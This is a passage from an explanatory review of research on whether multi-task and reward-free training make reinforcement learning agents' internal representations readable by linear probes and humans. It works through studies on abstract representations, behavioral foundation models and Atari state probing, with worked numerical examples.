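State abstraction has a different limit. It identifies information that an agent can discard, but a trained network may still keep it. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) describes a way to apply the theory to networks, treating a network's internal features as the abstraction from which the remaining layers estimate values. A network that sees red walls in one state and blue walls in another will usually have slightly different activations for the two. If the later layers ignore this difference, it doesn't reduce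 the agent's reward, so ordinary training puts little pressure on the network to remove it.

The class counts for the corridor are therefore minimums. An agent trained only to reach the end needs to distinguish 4 classes of state but may well distinguish all 16, just as AlphaZero represented far more than whether each move leads to a win, draw or loss, which is all that perfect play requires. A probe might find the wall colour in that agent as easily as in one trained to paint the walls. Adding tasks increases what the network must represent about the world, but the narrowly trained agent may already represent the same information.

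## Whether many tasks put knowledge into a readable form

Richens and colleagues' queries can't show how an agent stores what it knows. Researchers, many of them neuroscientists, have studied this by training networks on different numbers of tasks and examining how each network arranges what it has learned.

### Two layouts for the same facts

The network in the earlier example, which tracks monsters and pits, could use different layouts. In one, neuron 1 is active when a monster is ahead and neuron 2 when a pit is ahead. Another has four neurons, for "neither", "monster only", "pit only" and "both", and exactly one is active on any screen. A linear probe can read "monster" perfectly from either layout. In the second, it only has to add the "monster only" neuron to the "both" neuron.

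Suppose a researcher trains the probe only on screens without a pit. In the first layout, the probe learns to read neuron 1, which still works when a pit appears. In the second, it learns to compare the "monster only" and "neither" neurons. Both are inactive whenever there is a pit, so the probe cannot detect monsters on those screens.

Neuroscientists call the first layout *abstract*, in a sense unrelated to state abstraction. Each property has its own direction in the activations, which stays the same whatever the other properties are. The *parallelism score* measures this as the cosine of the angle between two changes in the activations, one when a monster appears on a screen without a pit and the other when a monster appears on a screen with a pit. The first layout scores 1 and the second scores 0.

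*A mathematical theory for understanding when abstract representations emerge in neural networks* (Wang, Johnston and Fusi, 2025) illustrates the same contrast with handwritten digits, which are either odd or even and either small or large. Both properties are equally easy to decode from either layout, so researchers can't distinguish the layouts by ordinary probe accuracy.

An abstract layout is much easier to read. Ten yes-or-no properties can combine in 1,024 ways, but a person would only need to learn ten directions, one for each property. Each property may still be spread over many neurons. A high score doesn't rule this out, because rotating the activations changes neither the angles nor the score.

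### From one task to ten

Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, generated inputs from five *latent factors*, variables that determine an input but that the network never observes directly. (Their illustration is a berry that varies in colour and shape.) A first network scrambled the factors into a pattern across 500 units, only about 4% of which were active for any one input. A second network received these patterns and learned several yes-or-no tasks at once. Each task split the five-dimensional space of factors with a random flat boundary, and the correct answer depended on which side the input lay.

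They then tested how well linear probes trained on one half of the factor space worked on the other. One probe learned a new yes-or-no distinction, and another learned to predict the factors' values.

After training on one task, the activations collapsed onto a single line that separated the two answers. After training on two tasks, they formed a two-dimensional layout. Once there were more tasks than factors, both probes performed close to the maximum the tests allow in the new half of the space.

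| Training tasks | Tasks needed for over 90% on a new distinction | Tasks needed for r² above 0.8 on factor values |
|---|---|---|
| Random boundaries | 8 | 9 |
| Boundaries that make one answer more common | 9 | 9 |
| Each task gives feedback in only half of the space | 14 | 14 |
| Each example gives feedback on only one task | 11 | 14 |

Predicting the factor values is the stricter test because the network was trained only on yes-or-no answers, which did not include how far an input lay from a boundary. Its activations nevertheless encoded that distance.

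In Johnston and Fusi's explanation, the last layer has to compute every answer as a weighted sum of the same activations. The answers to ten tasks about five factors are correlated, and most of their variation fits into about five dimensions. Training strengthens the part of the activations that matches these dimensions. With *P* tasks and *D* factors, that part has about min(*P*, *D*) dimensions, so training on fewer tasks than factors does not push the network to develop the remaining dimensions.

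A large number of tasks isn't enough, though. Johnston and Fusi also created tasks by cutting the factor space into a grid of blocks and giving each block a random answer. Knowing the answer to one grid task is little help in predicting the answer to another, and networks trained on 15 of them did not recover the factors. When they combined 15 ordinary tasks with more than 45 grid tasks, the representation became only moderately less abstract. Some of the tasks therefore have to share structure, but the network can also train on many unrelated ones. Games in which the same colours and shapes mean something different in each game might behave more like the grid tasks.

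The study also included a reinforcement learning version. An *actor* network produced one number for each task, and a separate *critic* network for each task learned to predict the reward. A number beyond a threshold earned a reward if its sign was right and a penalty if the sign was wrong. The actor learned less reliably than the supervised networks. Accuracy on individual tasks jumped from near chance to near perfect within a few rounds of training, but for some tasks this never happened in the time allowed. Still, with around ten tasks, the representations passed both probe tests.

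This is useful evidence because it varies the number of tasks in a network trained on rewards, but the reinforcement learning involved is very simple. The actor classifies one input at a time and answers every task at once, and its actions never affect what it sees next, whereas a maze agent pursues one goal at a time and each move affects what it sees later.

### Working out a position from several probabilities

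Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning*, prove that an ideal network with enough tasks must represent the latent factors, and they give a formula for extracting them. Let *x\** be a list of *D* factors. At each step, the network receives a measurement of *x\** with random noise of size σ added to each factor. A fixed function scrambles the measurement first, but never gives two different measurements the same scrambled form. The answer to task *i* is "yes" if

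cᵢ · x\* > bᵢ

Here cᵢ is the boundary's *normal*, a direction at right angles to it, and bᵢ sets how far the boundary lies from the origin. The network is optimal if, after *t* measurements, its output for each task is the correct probability of "yes" given everything it has received. The theorem also requires at least as many tasks as factors, normals that together span the whole space, and some noise.

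If ŷ is the list of output probabilities and C is the matrix whose rows are the normals, the best estimate of the factors is

μ = (CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ( (σ/√t) Φ⁻¹(ŷ) + b )

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations, and multiplying by σ/√t turns that into a distance from the boundary. The rest of the formula finds the point that best fits all the distances.

Take two factors and three tasks with zero offsets, let σ/√t be 0.1, and suppose the measurements so far average (0.1, −0.05).

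| Boundary normal | Signed distance from the boundary | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.841 |
| (0, 1) | −0.05 | 0.309 |
| (1, 1)/√2 | 0.035 | 0.638 |

Someone who has only the last column can work backwards. A probability of 0.841 corresponds to one standard deviation, which puts the point 0.1 on the "yes" side of the first boundary. The other two probabilities give −0.05 and 0.035. Multiplying these distances by Cᵀ gives (0.125, −0.025). The matrix (CᵀC)⁻¹ has 0.75 on its diagonal and −0.25 elsewhere, so the two coordinates are

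0.75 × 0.125 + 0.25 × 0.025 = 0.1 and −0.25 × 0.125 − 0.75 × 0.025 = −0.05

We can recover only the first coordinate from the first task alone. If we have only the third task, we learn that the coordinates add up to 0.05, but many other points, such as (0.05, 0), have the same sum.

The noise makes the probabilities informative. Without it, an ideal network would output "yes", "no" and "yes" with complete certainty, and its outputs would be the same for (0.4, −0.1). Training on more tasks can partly compensate by dividing the space into smaller regions, which may be why Johnston and Fusi's networks did well without noise.

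The first of the theorem's three conclusions is that the network's internal state must encode the estimate μ. This is about what information the state contains, not how the state represents it, because anything that determines the output probabilities also determines μ.

The second conclusion is that a linear probe can read μ from the state if the network's output function is sigmoid-like. Such a network computes a weighted sum for each task and converts it to a probability with an S-shaped curve. This curve has almost the same shape as Φ, so the weighted sums must be nearly proportional to the distances. In the example, replacing Φ⁻¹ with the sigmoid's inverse, scaled as Vafidis and colleagues specify, recovers (0.097, −0.048), which is very close.

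The third is that, with random boundaries, the directions for different factors become perpendicular as the tasks greatly outnumber the factors. In the example, moving along the first factor changes the three weighted sums in the proportions 1, 0 and 0.71, and moving along the second changes them in the proportions 0, 1 and 0.71. These directions are about 71 degrees apart. Adding a fourth task with normal (1, −1)/√2 would make the angle exactly 90 degrees.

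As written, the formula applies to the weighted sums, but a real network has adjustable weights between its hidden units and those sums. A linear probe is still guaranteed to be able to find the factors. However, the layout in the hidden units could be skewed even when the sums are perpendicular, so we need experiments to show what the hidden units do.

Vafidis and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which update an internal state as each measurement arrives, on tasks with two factors. They fitted a linear probe on three quarters of the factor space and tested it on the remaining quarter. The median r² was 0.96, against 0.97 for a probe fitted on the whole space. With more factors, probes did badly when there were fewer tasks than factors and much better when there were more. The directions representing the factors became nearly perpendicular only when tasks greatly outnumbered factors.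 In transformers, the type of network behind most language models, this happened once there were as many tasks as factors, so the architecture can affect the layout even when the tasks are the same.

More noise during training also made the networks' representations more abstract. Three tasks with extra noise could make them as abstract as about twelve tasks without it. The extra noise lowered the networks' accuracy on their tasks to just over 90%, so an agent that performs slightly worse can be easier to understand.

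No trained agent is optimal, and the proof allows for some error. If a network's mistakes on different tasks are independent and average to zero, the error in the recovered factors shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where *N* is the number of tasks. Suppose the network in the example gives 0.80 for the first task when it should give 0.841. Using the first task alone would put the first coordinate at 0.084, while using all three would put it at 0.088. But an agent's mistakes are unlikely to be independent. If it misjudges the position of a wall, it will make related mistakes in every task that involves the wall, and adding more of those tasks won't cancel them out.

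### Which directions are the concepts?

In these studies, the experimenters choose the factors, build the tasks from them, and then look for the same factors in the activations. The tasks don't determine which factors are natural, so Vafidis and colleagues' result explains less than they suggest about why networks often arrive at concepts that people can interpret.

Suppose the two factors in the example are an object's height and width. We could also describe the same objects by their overall size (height plus width) and elongation (height minus width). Every flat boundary in one description is also flat in the other, so the three tasks and their probabilities fit both equally well. The estimate is (0.1, −0.05) in height and width, and (0.05, 0.15) in size and elongation. The two directions are perpendicular in both descriptions, so perpendicularity doesn't favor either one. A person who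 already has the concept of height can find it with a probe, but someone without it finds a two-dimensional space with nothing to indicate which axes to use.

In both the recurrent networks and the transformers, single units responded to mixtures of the two factors, so looking at individual neurons doesn't always show what a network represents. Wang and colleagues prove a more encouraging result for a narrower case, in which each task is to output one latent label directly, such as whether a digit is odd. In a network with one hidden layer and a penalty on large weights, every optimal solution has a parallelism score of 1 if the inputs are uncorrelated with one another or already somewhat aligned with the labels. With ReLU units, each active neuron also responds to just one value of one label.

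A human reader would want this arrangement, with one label per axis, and it arises because each task depends on a single label. If each task instead depended on a random combination of the factors, the tasks would not favour any particular set of axes. Training on many tasks should therefore favour human concepts to the extent that many of the tasks each depend on only one such concept.

Real tasks will often depend on combinations, and the theory of Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, shows what this costs. For the concept "monster ahead", let ν be the amount that a dataset varies with the combination "exactly one of monster and pit", divided by the amount that it varies with "monster" itself. With ν_x for the inputs and ν_y for the required answers, the parallelism score at the end of training is

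(1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y))

If the answers only depend on monsters and pits separately, ν_y is 0 and the score is 1. If ν_x is 1 and ν_y is 1/4, the score falls to 1/3.

This law is exact for a simplified network with no nonlinear units. In networks with ReLU units, Yang and colleagues found that the score depends less on the required answers and more on the inputs, so the choice of tasks has less influence on the layout. They also trained a deep image network on pictures of coloured 3D shapes. Its score went up and down during training and levelled off well below 1, a less neat result than theories of perfect abstraction predict.

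### Seven tasks on one map

*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) comes closer to separating what a network knows from how it stores that knowledge. The study uses a flat map of 5,075 real cities, each with a random identification number. A small transformer learned to complete text with geometric facts about the numbered cities, such as the distance between two of them. Its training text never included the cities' coordinates.

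Park defined seven tasks. Four have numerical answers: the distance between two cities, the area of a triangle, the size of an angle, and the perimeter of a shape. The other three are to determine the compass direction from one city to another, whether a city lies inside the outline formed by others, and whether two line segments cross.

Models trained on a single task arranged the cities in very different ways. The distance task produced thread-like structures, the angle task a two-dimensional sheet, the compass task fragmented clusters, and the inside task a diffuse cloud. Yet linear probes could recover the coordinates from all but one of these models, with r² close to 1. The exception was the model trained on the crossing task, which failed to learn that task alone but learned it when also trained on any other task.

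The single-task models therefore already had nearly all the information, and additional tasks changed its layout. Park compared models with no tasks in common, such as one trained on distances and triangle areas and another trained on perimeters and the inside task. Their similarity, measured by CKA, rose with the number of tasks and levelled off at about 0.85 in the later layers. With more tasks, the layouts also varied less between training runs that differed only in their random start. Park takes this as partial support for one explanation of the Platonic representation hypothesis, the idea that capable networks converge on a shared representation of reality.

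The model trained on all seven tasks gives more direct evidence about legibility. Park plotted its activations along the directions in which they varied most. This method uses no labels, but it produced a recognisable map of the world that looked almost as good as the one a probe recovers after training on the true coordinates. A researcher who didn't know the model was about geography could have discovered it from this plot, but not from the threads of the distance model.

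The seven-task model's clearer map could be due partly to its more varied training text, not only to the number of tasks. Every model was trained on 42 million lines, but each task supplied only a million different ones, so the single-task models were trained on the same million lines 42 times, while the seven-task model was trained on seven million lines six times. Training a single-task model on seven million different lines would help separate the two explanations.

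Park then tested whether the map stayed coherent after adding 100 invented cities in the Atlantic, called Atlantis. Park trained the seven-task model further on examples of one task that included these cities, mixed with some of the original text. After further training on angles, the model could largely use the new cities in its other tasks too, but after further training on distances, it could use them only for distances.

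Models trained further on certain pairs of tasks that included distance did worse than models trained on the better of the two tasks alone. When distance was one of the tasks, a probe fitted to the original cities also misplaced the invented cities of Atlantis by nearly ten times as much as when it was not. A model that had Atlantis in its data from the start located it as accurately as anywhere else, so the invented cities were not inherently hard to place.

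Park calls distance a *divergent* task because the distance model's layout was the least like the others. Park proposes that further training on distances stores the new cities in directions that the shared map doesn't use, but stresses that the evidence is a correlation and doesn't show the mechanism.

Even so, the result suggests that a readable map may stop showing everything an agent knows as the agent keeps learning. Multi-task training had produced a readable map, but after the distance training, a person who inspected it would find Atlantis in the wrong place, although the model could answer questions about distances to it.

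### Agents with many goals

Park's models predict text, and most of the other networks in these experiments learned from correct answers. Agents that learn many goals by acting in a world have received much less attention. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) includes one of the few analyses of such agents' internals. Its agents acted in XLand, a generated 3D world with a vast number of possible games. A goal in XLand specifies relations between objects, such as "the black pyramid is on the orange floor", and can include several alternatives. The agent receives its goal and an image of what is in front of it.

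The researchers recorded activations from 30,000 episodes on test tasks. For each of three parts of the network, they fitted a *Kohonen network*, which arranges activation patterns on a flat disc so that similar patterns lie close together. They coloured each spot on the disc by how often a given property held there, such as whether the agent was holding an object. They counted a property as represented if they could predict it from the spot alone with at least 80% balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates for states with the property and states without it. They made the discs without labels, so this method is closer to Park's unlabelled map than to an ordinary probe.

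Several human concepts passed. The agent's memory module represented whether it was early in the episode and whether the agent was holding something. The network also represented whether the agent was in a rewarding state, which is more impressive because the agent never receives its reward as an input and has to work it out from the picture and the goal. For that concept and three others, a single spot on the disc detected each one with over 75% balanced accuracy.

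The researchers checked whether the agent represented the state of all the relations in its goal, including those in options it might not be pursuing, and found this in none of the three parts. They concluded that the agent understood its world very well but focused on the option it was following. The corridor agent could also focus this way when it received its task as an input. Training on thousands of goals may therefore produce many partial representations of the world instead of a single general one.

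The method cannot establish that the information was missing, because mapping activations onto a flat disc preserves only their broadest patterns. A linear probe might have found the relations the agent was not pursuing. Some of the successes may also be due more to the network's design than to the number of goals. The agent is built to predict which relations hold and to estimate a separate value for each option. In one episode, the estimate for bringing the black pyramid to a yellow sphere rose sharply when the sphere came into view, and the agent abandoned its plan to put the pyramid on the orange floor. An observer could follow this change because the designers had given each option its own output.

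The analysis's main limitation is that it doesn't compare the agent with one trained on a single game. It shows that some human concepts are readable in an agent with very broad training, but it can't show that the breadth helped. McGrath and colleagues also found readable human concepts in AlphaZero, which was trained with one reward.

More recent work on multi-task agents has looked for specialised parts instead of shared concepts. *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* (2026) studied a simulated underwater vehicle that receives its task as an input, and identified separate subnetworks for navigating to a crab and to a shell. The paper reports finding no earlier work on the internals of this type of network. The XLand analysis arguably counts, but the field is small. Separate subnetworks could make an agent easier to analyse in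 parts, but they would also weaken the argument for a shared layout, because that argument assumes that many tasks have to use the same activations.

*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) warns researchers not to assume that the features inside robot controllers that follow written instructions will be clean or will transfer between tasks. It cites studies in which robots completed their tasks without any general understanding of them.

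The mathematical results don't apply directly to agents like these. Vafidis and colleagues' network has to report a probability for every task at once. They argue that the tasks must constrain the representation simultaneously, and that this is why networks that switch between tasks according to context typically don't have disentangled representations. An agent that chooses one action for one goal has a weaker requirement, because it only needs to know which action is best, not by how much. An agent that estimated the value of many goals in every state would be closer to the theorem's setup, since value functions give graded estimates, but the proof doesn't cover it.

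Learning to predict may be another way to train a network on many tasks at once. Johnston and Fusi point to networks that learn to predict the results of their own actions, which also develop low-dimensional and possibly abstract representations. They suggest treating this kind of prediction as a form of multi-task learning, since predicting the result of each action is a different task that depends on the same underlying factors, and none of these tasks requires a reward.

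## Agents pretrained without reward

An agent can learn to predict the results of its actions without any reward. A behavioral foundation model extends this by learning to predict where each of a very large set of policies would lead in the long run. When someone later specifies a reward, a short calculation converts it into a list of numbers that selects a policy. Such an agent has to learn a lot about its world before it is given a task, but its training does little to constrain how it stores that knowledge.

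### Predicting where a policy leads

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, introduced the method that BFM-Zero and several other systems build on. It starts from the *successor measure*, which is the time that a policy will spend in each state, with later time counting for less:

M^π(s, a, s′) = Σ γᵗ P(the agent is in s′ after t steps), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

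The agent starts in state *s* with action *a* and then follows the policy π. (Touati and Ollivier count pairs of states and actions, but counting states is enough when the reward depends only on the state.)

In the corridor with four positions, consider an agent that starts at the left-hand end, always steps right and stays at the right-hand end once it arrives. With a discount factor of 0.9, its successor measure for the four positions is 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 7.29. None of these numbers depends on a reward, but together they give the policy's value under any reward:

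Q(s, a) = Σ M^π(s, a, s′) r(s′), summed over all states s′

If each step at the right-hand end earns 1 point, the policy is worth 7.29. If each step in the second position also loses 2 points, the policy is worth 7.29 − 1.8 = 5.49.

The successor measure of one policy doesn't show which policy is best. With the lamp and the wall colour included, the corridor has 16 states and four actions, so there are more than four billion policies that pick one fixed action for each state. An agent can't store a separate table for each policy.

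### How a reward becomes a vector

Touati and Ollivier compress all these tables into two networks. The *forward map* F takes a state, an action and a vector *z* that identifies a policy, and the *backward map* B takes a state that the agent might reach. Each outputs a vector of the same length *d*, and training adjusts them until

M^{π_z}(s, a, s′) ≈ (F(s, a, z) · B(s′)) ρ(s′)

where ρ(s′) is the share of the training data in state s′. The dot product of F and B is large when the policy often leads from the first state to the second. In state *s*, the policy π_z takes the action with the largest F(s, a, z) · z.

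The vector for a new reward is the average of r(s)B(s) over the training data. For example, suppose a world has two rooms, the agent chooses at each step which room to be in next, and half the training data comes from each room. One exact solution sets B to (1, 0) for the left room and (0, 1) for the right room. The entries of F are then twice the discounted time that the agent will spend in each room.

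Suppose the agent is in the left room and the reward is 1 point for each step in the right room. The reward's vector is z = (0, 0.5). Going right at once gives 1 unit of time on the left and 9 on the right, so F is (2, 18) and F · z is 9. Going left first gives 1.9 units on the left and 8.1 on the right, so F is (3.8, 16.2) and F · z is 8.1. The agent therefore goes right, without further training.

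This policy is optimal because F · z is its true value under the new reward, and the policy always takes the action with the highest value. A policy that is greedy with respect to its own values cannot be improved. Touati and Ollivier prove that exact maps give an optimal policy for every bounded reward. They also prove that if imperfect training leaves the maps with an average error of at most ε, the policy's return is below the optimum by at most 3ε times the highest return that rewards of that size could give.

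F has to predict the behaviour of policies that F itself defines. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) calls this difficulty a circular dependency and looks for a simpler method.

The number of entries in the vectors limits what the agent can be asked to do. In a world with many states, an exact solution would need vectors with very many entries, although about 100 were enough for navigation in Touati and Ollivier's experiments. If the corridor agent's B ignored the wall colour, and the colour varied independently of everything else, a reward for blue walls would produce the same vector as a constant reward, apart from its magnitude, so the agent would have no reason to paint anything.

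People can also restrict B on purpose. In a version of Ms. Pac-Man, Touati and Ollivier trained B on only the character's position on the screen, so the agent could optimize any reward that depended only on position, but no others. This makes learning easier, and it also means a human chose the concept the vectors describe.

Training draws many random vectors *z*, each standing for some reward, and improves the policy for each one. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore calls the method "pseudo reward-free". It resembles multi-task training on an unlimited number of unnamed tasks, but these tasks are random combinations of the agent's own features, so they favour no particular set of axes.

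### Predicting representations instead of states

Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues (2025), in *TD-JEPA*, reach a similar result by training an agent to predict its own future representations. A *state encoder* φ turns the present situation into a vector for choosing actions. A *task encoder* ψ turns each situation into a vector for describing rewards. A predictor T then learns to satisfy

T(φ(s), a, z) ≈ ψ(s′) + γ T(φ(s′), a′, z)

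where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that policy *z* would take there. In words, the prediction made now should equal the next state's representation plus the discounted prediction made from that state. The agent can learn this from recorded single steps, even if other policies produced them. With ψ equal to (1, 0) in the left room and (0, 1) in the right one, T would learn the discounted future time in each room.

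Separate encoders are useful because the two jobs need different information. Bagatella and colleagues give the example of a robot in a building, which needs its joint angles to walk but might need only the building's layout to describe where it should go. A concept could therefore be easy for a human to find in one encoder and hard to find in the other.

A penalty that pushes the coordinates to be uncorrelated and similar in size keeps the encoders from giving every state the same vector. Bagatella and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified version with linear predictors, the representations do not collapse if they start from suitable values. In tests on 65 tasks, the full method matched or beat earlier ones, and its advantage was clearest when the agent learned from images.

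To pursue a new reward, the agent needs a sample of states labelled with their rewards. Linear regression finds the *z* for which ψ(s) · z best fits those labels, and the policy then takes the action with the largest T · z. This regression is a linear probe. If the labels are 1 when the corridor's lamp is on and 0 when it is off, the quality of the fit shows how well a linear probe can decode "the lamp is on" from the task encoder, and the resulting policy shows whether the agent can act on that information.

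Few other agents have a built-in probe, but someone who doesn't know which concept to look for still has to start by examining the individual coordinates of the agent's representation.

### Why the coordinates need not mean anything

The two-room agent's vectors are easy to read because each coordinate stands for one room. Rotating all the vectors by 30 degrees makes each coordinate a mix of both rooms and changes nothing else.

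| Quantity | Original axes | Rotated axes |
|---|---|---|
| B for the left room | (1, 0) | (0.87, −0.5) |
| B for the right room | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.87) |
| z for the reward in the right room | (0, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.43) |
| F for going right at once | (2, 18) | (10.73, 14.59) |
| F for going left first | (3.8, 16.2) | (11.39, 12.13) |
| Value of going right at once | 9 | 9 |
| Value of going left first | 8.1 | 8.1 |

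Each coordinate now mixes two things, as with the monsters and pits, but the agent behaves as before because a rotation leaves dot products unchanged. Other changes, such as doubling B and halving F, also leave their product the same. Touati and Ollivier acknowledge that training doesn't determine the two maps uniquely and add a term that normalises B. A term that makes coordinates uncorrelated and equal in size rules out stretching but still permits every rotation.

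Nakshbandi, An and Du (2026) prove in *Sparse-TD-JEPA* that TD-JEPA's training objective does not favor a tidy set of axes over a scrambled one in the task encoder's output. If that output is rotated and the predictors, policy inputs and task vectors rotate with it, every term in the objective keeps its value. Regression on a new reward also gives the same estimates and the same policy.

The proof covers only the objective, not the rest of the training process. Nothing in the objective makes concepts likely to line up with particular axes, but an optimiser that adjusts each weight separately might still favour some axes by accident. Bau and colleagues found concepts lined up with the neurons of an image network whose task didn't require it.

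A more general theorem suggests that the problem extends beyond these algorithms. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method is guaranteed to find a disentangled representation from unlabelled observations alone unless it makes assumptions about both the model and the data.

For example, if a program draws rectangles whose height and width vary independently, each following the same bell curve, then their size and elongation also vary independently and follow bell curves. A second program could choose size and elongation first and draw the same rectangles equally often, so nobody could tell from the rectangles whether a disentangled representation should separate height from width or size from elongation.

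The theorem extends this to any set of two or more factors that vary independently and continuously. One way to build the rival description is to rescale each factor to follow a bell curve, rotate the factors together and then undo the rescaling. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that even unlimited data wouldn't show which description is right.

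Disentangling may still be possible in practice despite the theorem. The commentary adds that real data may have structure that the theorem ignores, and that some models may naturally learn the right factors. According to *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), the theorem covers only factors that vary independently, although a similar result probably holds for other factors.

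An agent's data also include the order of events and the actions it took, which a collection of separate pictures lacks. In the corridor, pressing the switch changes the lamp but not the position. An objective that favored representations in which each action changes few coordinates would therefore encourage giving the lamp its own coordinate. TD-JEPA's objective instead treats all rotations of the representation alike, so it can't select the natural axes, even though the data may well identify them.

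### Making the coordinates sparse

Nakshbandi and colleagues change the objective so that it favors some axes over others, with the aim of improving performance. Many of the tasks give a reward in fewer than 1% of the recorded steps, and the regression has to find *z* from those few examples. They argue that only a handful of the task encoder's coordinates may track anything relevant to a given reward, while the rest vary for other reasons. The regression still gives every coordinate a weight, so accidental correlations add noise to the estimated reward. This explanation is plausible, but they base it on how the encoder learns and did not measure what each coordinate tracks.

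Their remedy adds one line of code. TD-JEPA rescales each task vector to a fixed length, √d, where d is the number of coordinates. The new line penalises the sum of the coordinates' absolute values (the L1 norm). With two coordinates, (1.41, 0) and (1, 1) have the same length, but their sums are 1.41 and 2, so the penalty is smaller for the first. With the 50 coordinates used in the experiments, the sum ranges from about 7 when only one coordinate is nonzero to 50 when all are equal in magnitude. Penalising the ordinary length would have no effect, since that length is fixed.

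The change raised the average success rate on OGBench, a collection of simulated navigation, manipulation and puzzle tasks, from 38.0% to 48.4%. On a second collection of movement tasks, the average score rose from 661 to 714. The sparse version beat the original in all 13 groups of tasks, but it wasn't always the best method. In one maze group, it succeeded 26.6% of the time, while the forward-backward method succeeded 51.6% of the time.

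Nakshbandi and colleagues attribute the gains to a sharper estimate of the reward near the goal, but something else must have contributed too. In most groups, the sparse agent's estimates did follow the distance to the goal, or the true reward, more closely. But in large-maze navigation, success rose from 57.2% to 70.6% without a statistically significant improvement in this measure, and in one puzzle group it rose from 15.6% to 22.0% although neither agent's estimates followed the distance at all.

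Better performance also doesn't mean that the axes have become easier to read. The team proved that rotating a fixed set of features into a sparser arrangement changes neither the estimates nor the policies, so the gain must come from the penalty leading the encoder to learn different features. It is unclear whether those features are also more meaningful, and the team leaves the study of what individual dimensions encode to future work.

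The sparsity penalty may not favor the more readable layout. The sparsest possible representation of a state has one active coordinate, as in the four-neuron layout for monsters and pits. The more readable layout, with one neuron per danger, has two active coordinates when both dangers are present, so it incurs a larger penalty in those states. The prediction losses may favor the readable layout instead, so the outcome in a trained agent is hard to predict. The penalty also applies to each state separately, and Nakshbandi and colleagues note that it doesn't force different states to share the same few coordinates.

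### A "smooth and semantic" space of movements

*BFM-Zero* makes the strongest claim that a behavioral foundation model can be understood by humans. It uses one policy to make a humanoid robot follow recorded motions, reach poses and optimize for rewards. It describes the space of vectors *z* as "smooth and semantic" and as an interpretable representation of the robot's behaviour.

Two kinds of evidence support this. The team plotted the vectors using t-SNE, a method that draws long vectors as points in a picture and tries to keep neighbours together, and movements of a similar style formed clusters. They also gave the policy a vector halfway between those for two different movements, and both the simulated and the real robot made a sensible intermediate movement.

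These results make "smooth" a fair description. "Semantic" is harder to judge, because the team didn't test whether anyone could read a named property, such as walking speed or arm height, from a vector. Some clustering is also expected. The system computes a recorded motion's vector by adding up B over a short stretch of poses, so motions with similar poses will get similar vectors as long as B changes gradually. Rotation preserves every distance and halfway point, so the same pictures and movements would result even if no single coordinate meant anything.

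A better argument for legibility is that a person who can state a concept as a formula can find a direction for it in the space and see what the robot does when it follows that direction. For example, someone can write a reward for raising the arms and another for walking backwards, and add the two. The vector for a reward is an average of r(s)B(s), so the vector for the sum is the sum of the vectors (before any rescaling), and the robot walks backwards with its arms raised.

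The resulting behaviour can still be hard to predict. *BFM-Zero* computed vectors for the same arm-raising reward from different samples of the training data, and the robot's behaviour varied. This variety is useful to a robot designer, but it means that someone trying to interpret a vector can't predict much of the movement from the reward alone.

The vectors may also be imprecise about things people find basic. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *P-BFM*, extended the approach to rough terrain and found that such vectors could preserve the pattern of a movement but not the robot's overall progress, so a robot might drift off course or step in place in front of an obstacle. They fixed this by giving the policy its target heading and speed as separate inputs. They also gave the backward map no information about the terrain, so that a vector would represent the same intention on any terrain.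 Both changes make the system easier to understand, but the designers chose these concepts themselves.

### Reading game variables from reward-free encoders

To test whether training without reward makes concepts readable, researchers need a list of concepts and a way to measure how readable each one is. Anand, Racah and colleagues built such a test from 22 Atari games (*Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, 2019). Atari consoles keep the state of a game in 128 bytes of memory. The team used annotated copies of the games' code to find which bytes stored 308 variables, including the score, the clock and the positions of the player, enemies and balls.

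"Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari" trained image encoders on recorded play without rewards or labels, then froze the encoders and fitted linear probes to predict the game's state variables. Its own method, ST-DIM, learns to match a screen and its patches with the next screen. For comparison, the paper included an untrained network and a supervised one trained directly on the labels. The score is F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect probe.

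| Encoder | Average F1, random play | Average F1, skilled agent's play |
|---|---|---|
| None (always guess the most common value) | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Untrained network | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Autoencoder that rebuilds the screen | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Network that predicts the next screen | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| ST-DIM | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Supervised network | 0.82 | 0.78 |

ST-DIM made the variables much easier to read than they were in an untrained network. On random play in Bowling, it scored 0.96, about the same as the supervised network's 0.95. In Boxing, it scored 0.58 and the supervised network scored 0.83. The autoencoder did no better than the untrained network, so removing the reward isn't enough by itself to make the variables easier to read.

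In the game Boxing, three methods trained without reward made different concepts readable because their objectives differed. The screen displays a clock, and an encoder can match each screen with its successor from the clock alone. CPC, another method of this type, scored 0.79 for the clock but only 0.19 for the player's horizontal position. ST-DIM also has to match patches of the screen that don't show the clock, and it scored 0.92 for the clock and 0.56 for the position. The network that predicts the next screen scored higher for the position (0.54) than for the clock (0.27), because the boxers cover more of the picture.

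### The reward-trained encoder in the same test

In an appendix, Anand and colleagues ran the same probes on agents that had learned from each game's reward. The agents used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and trained for 50 million frames with the same basic encoder. The probes' average F1 was 0.27 on these agents, well below the 0.62 for ST-DIM on frames from the same source and also below the 0.38 for the untrained network. The reward-trained encoder beat the untrained one in only one game, Tennis.

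Taken at face value, this is the best evidence that training without reward makes human concepts more readable than training on a single reward does. Anand and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and there are several reasons to agree.

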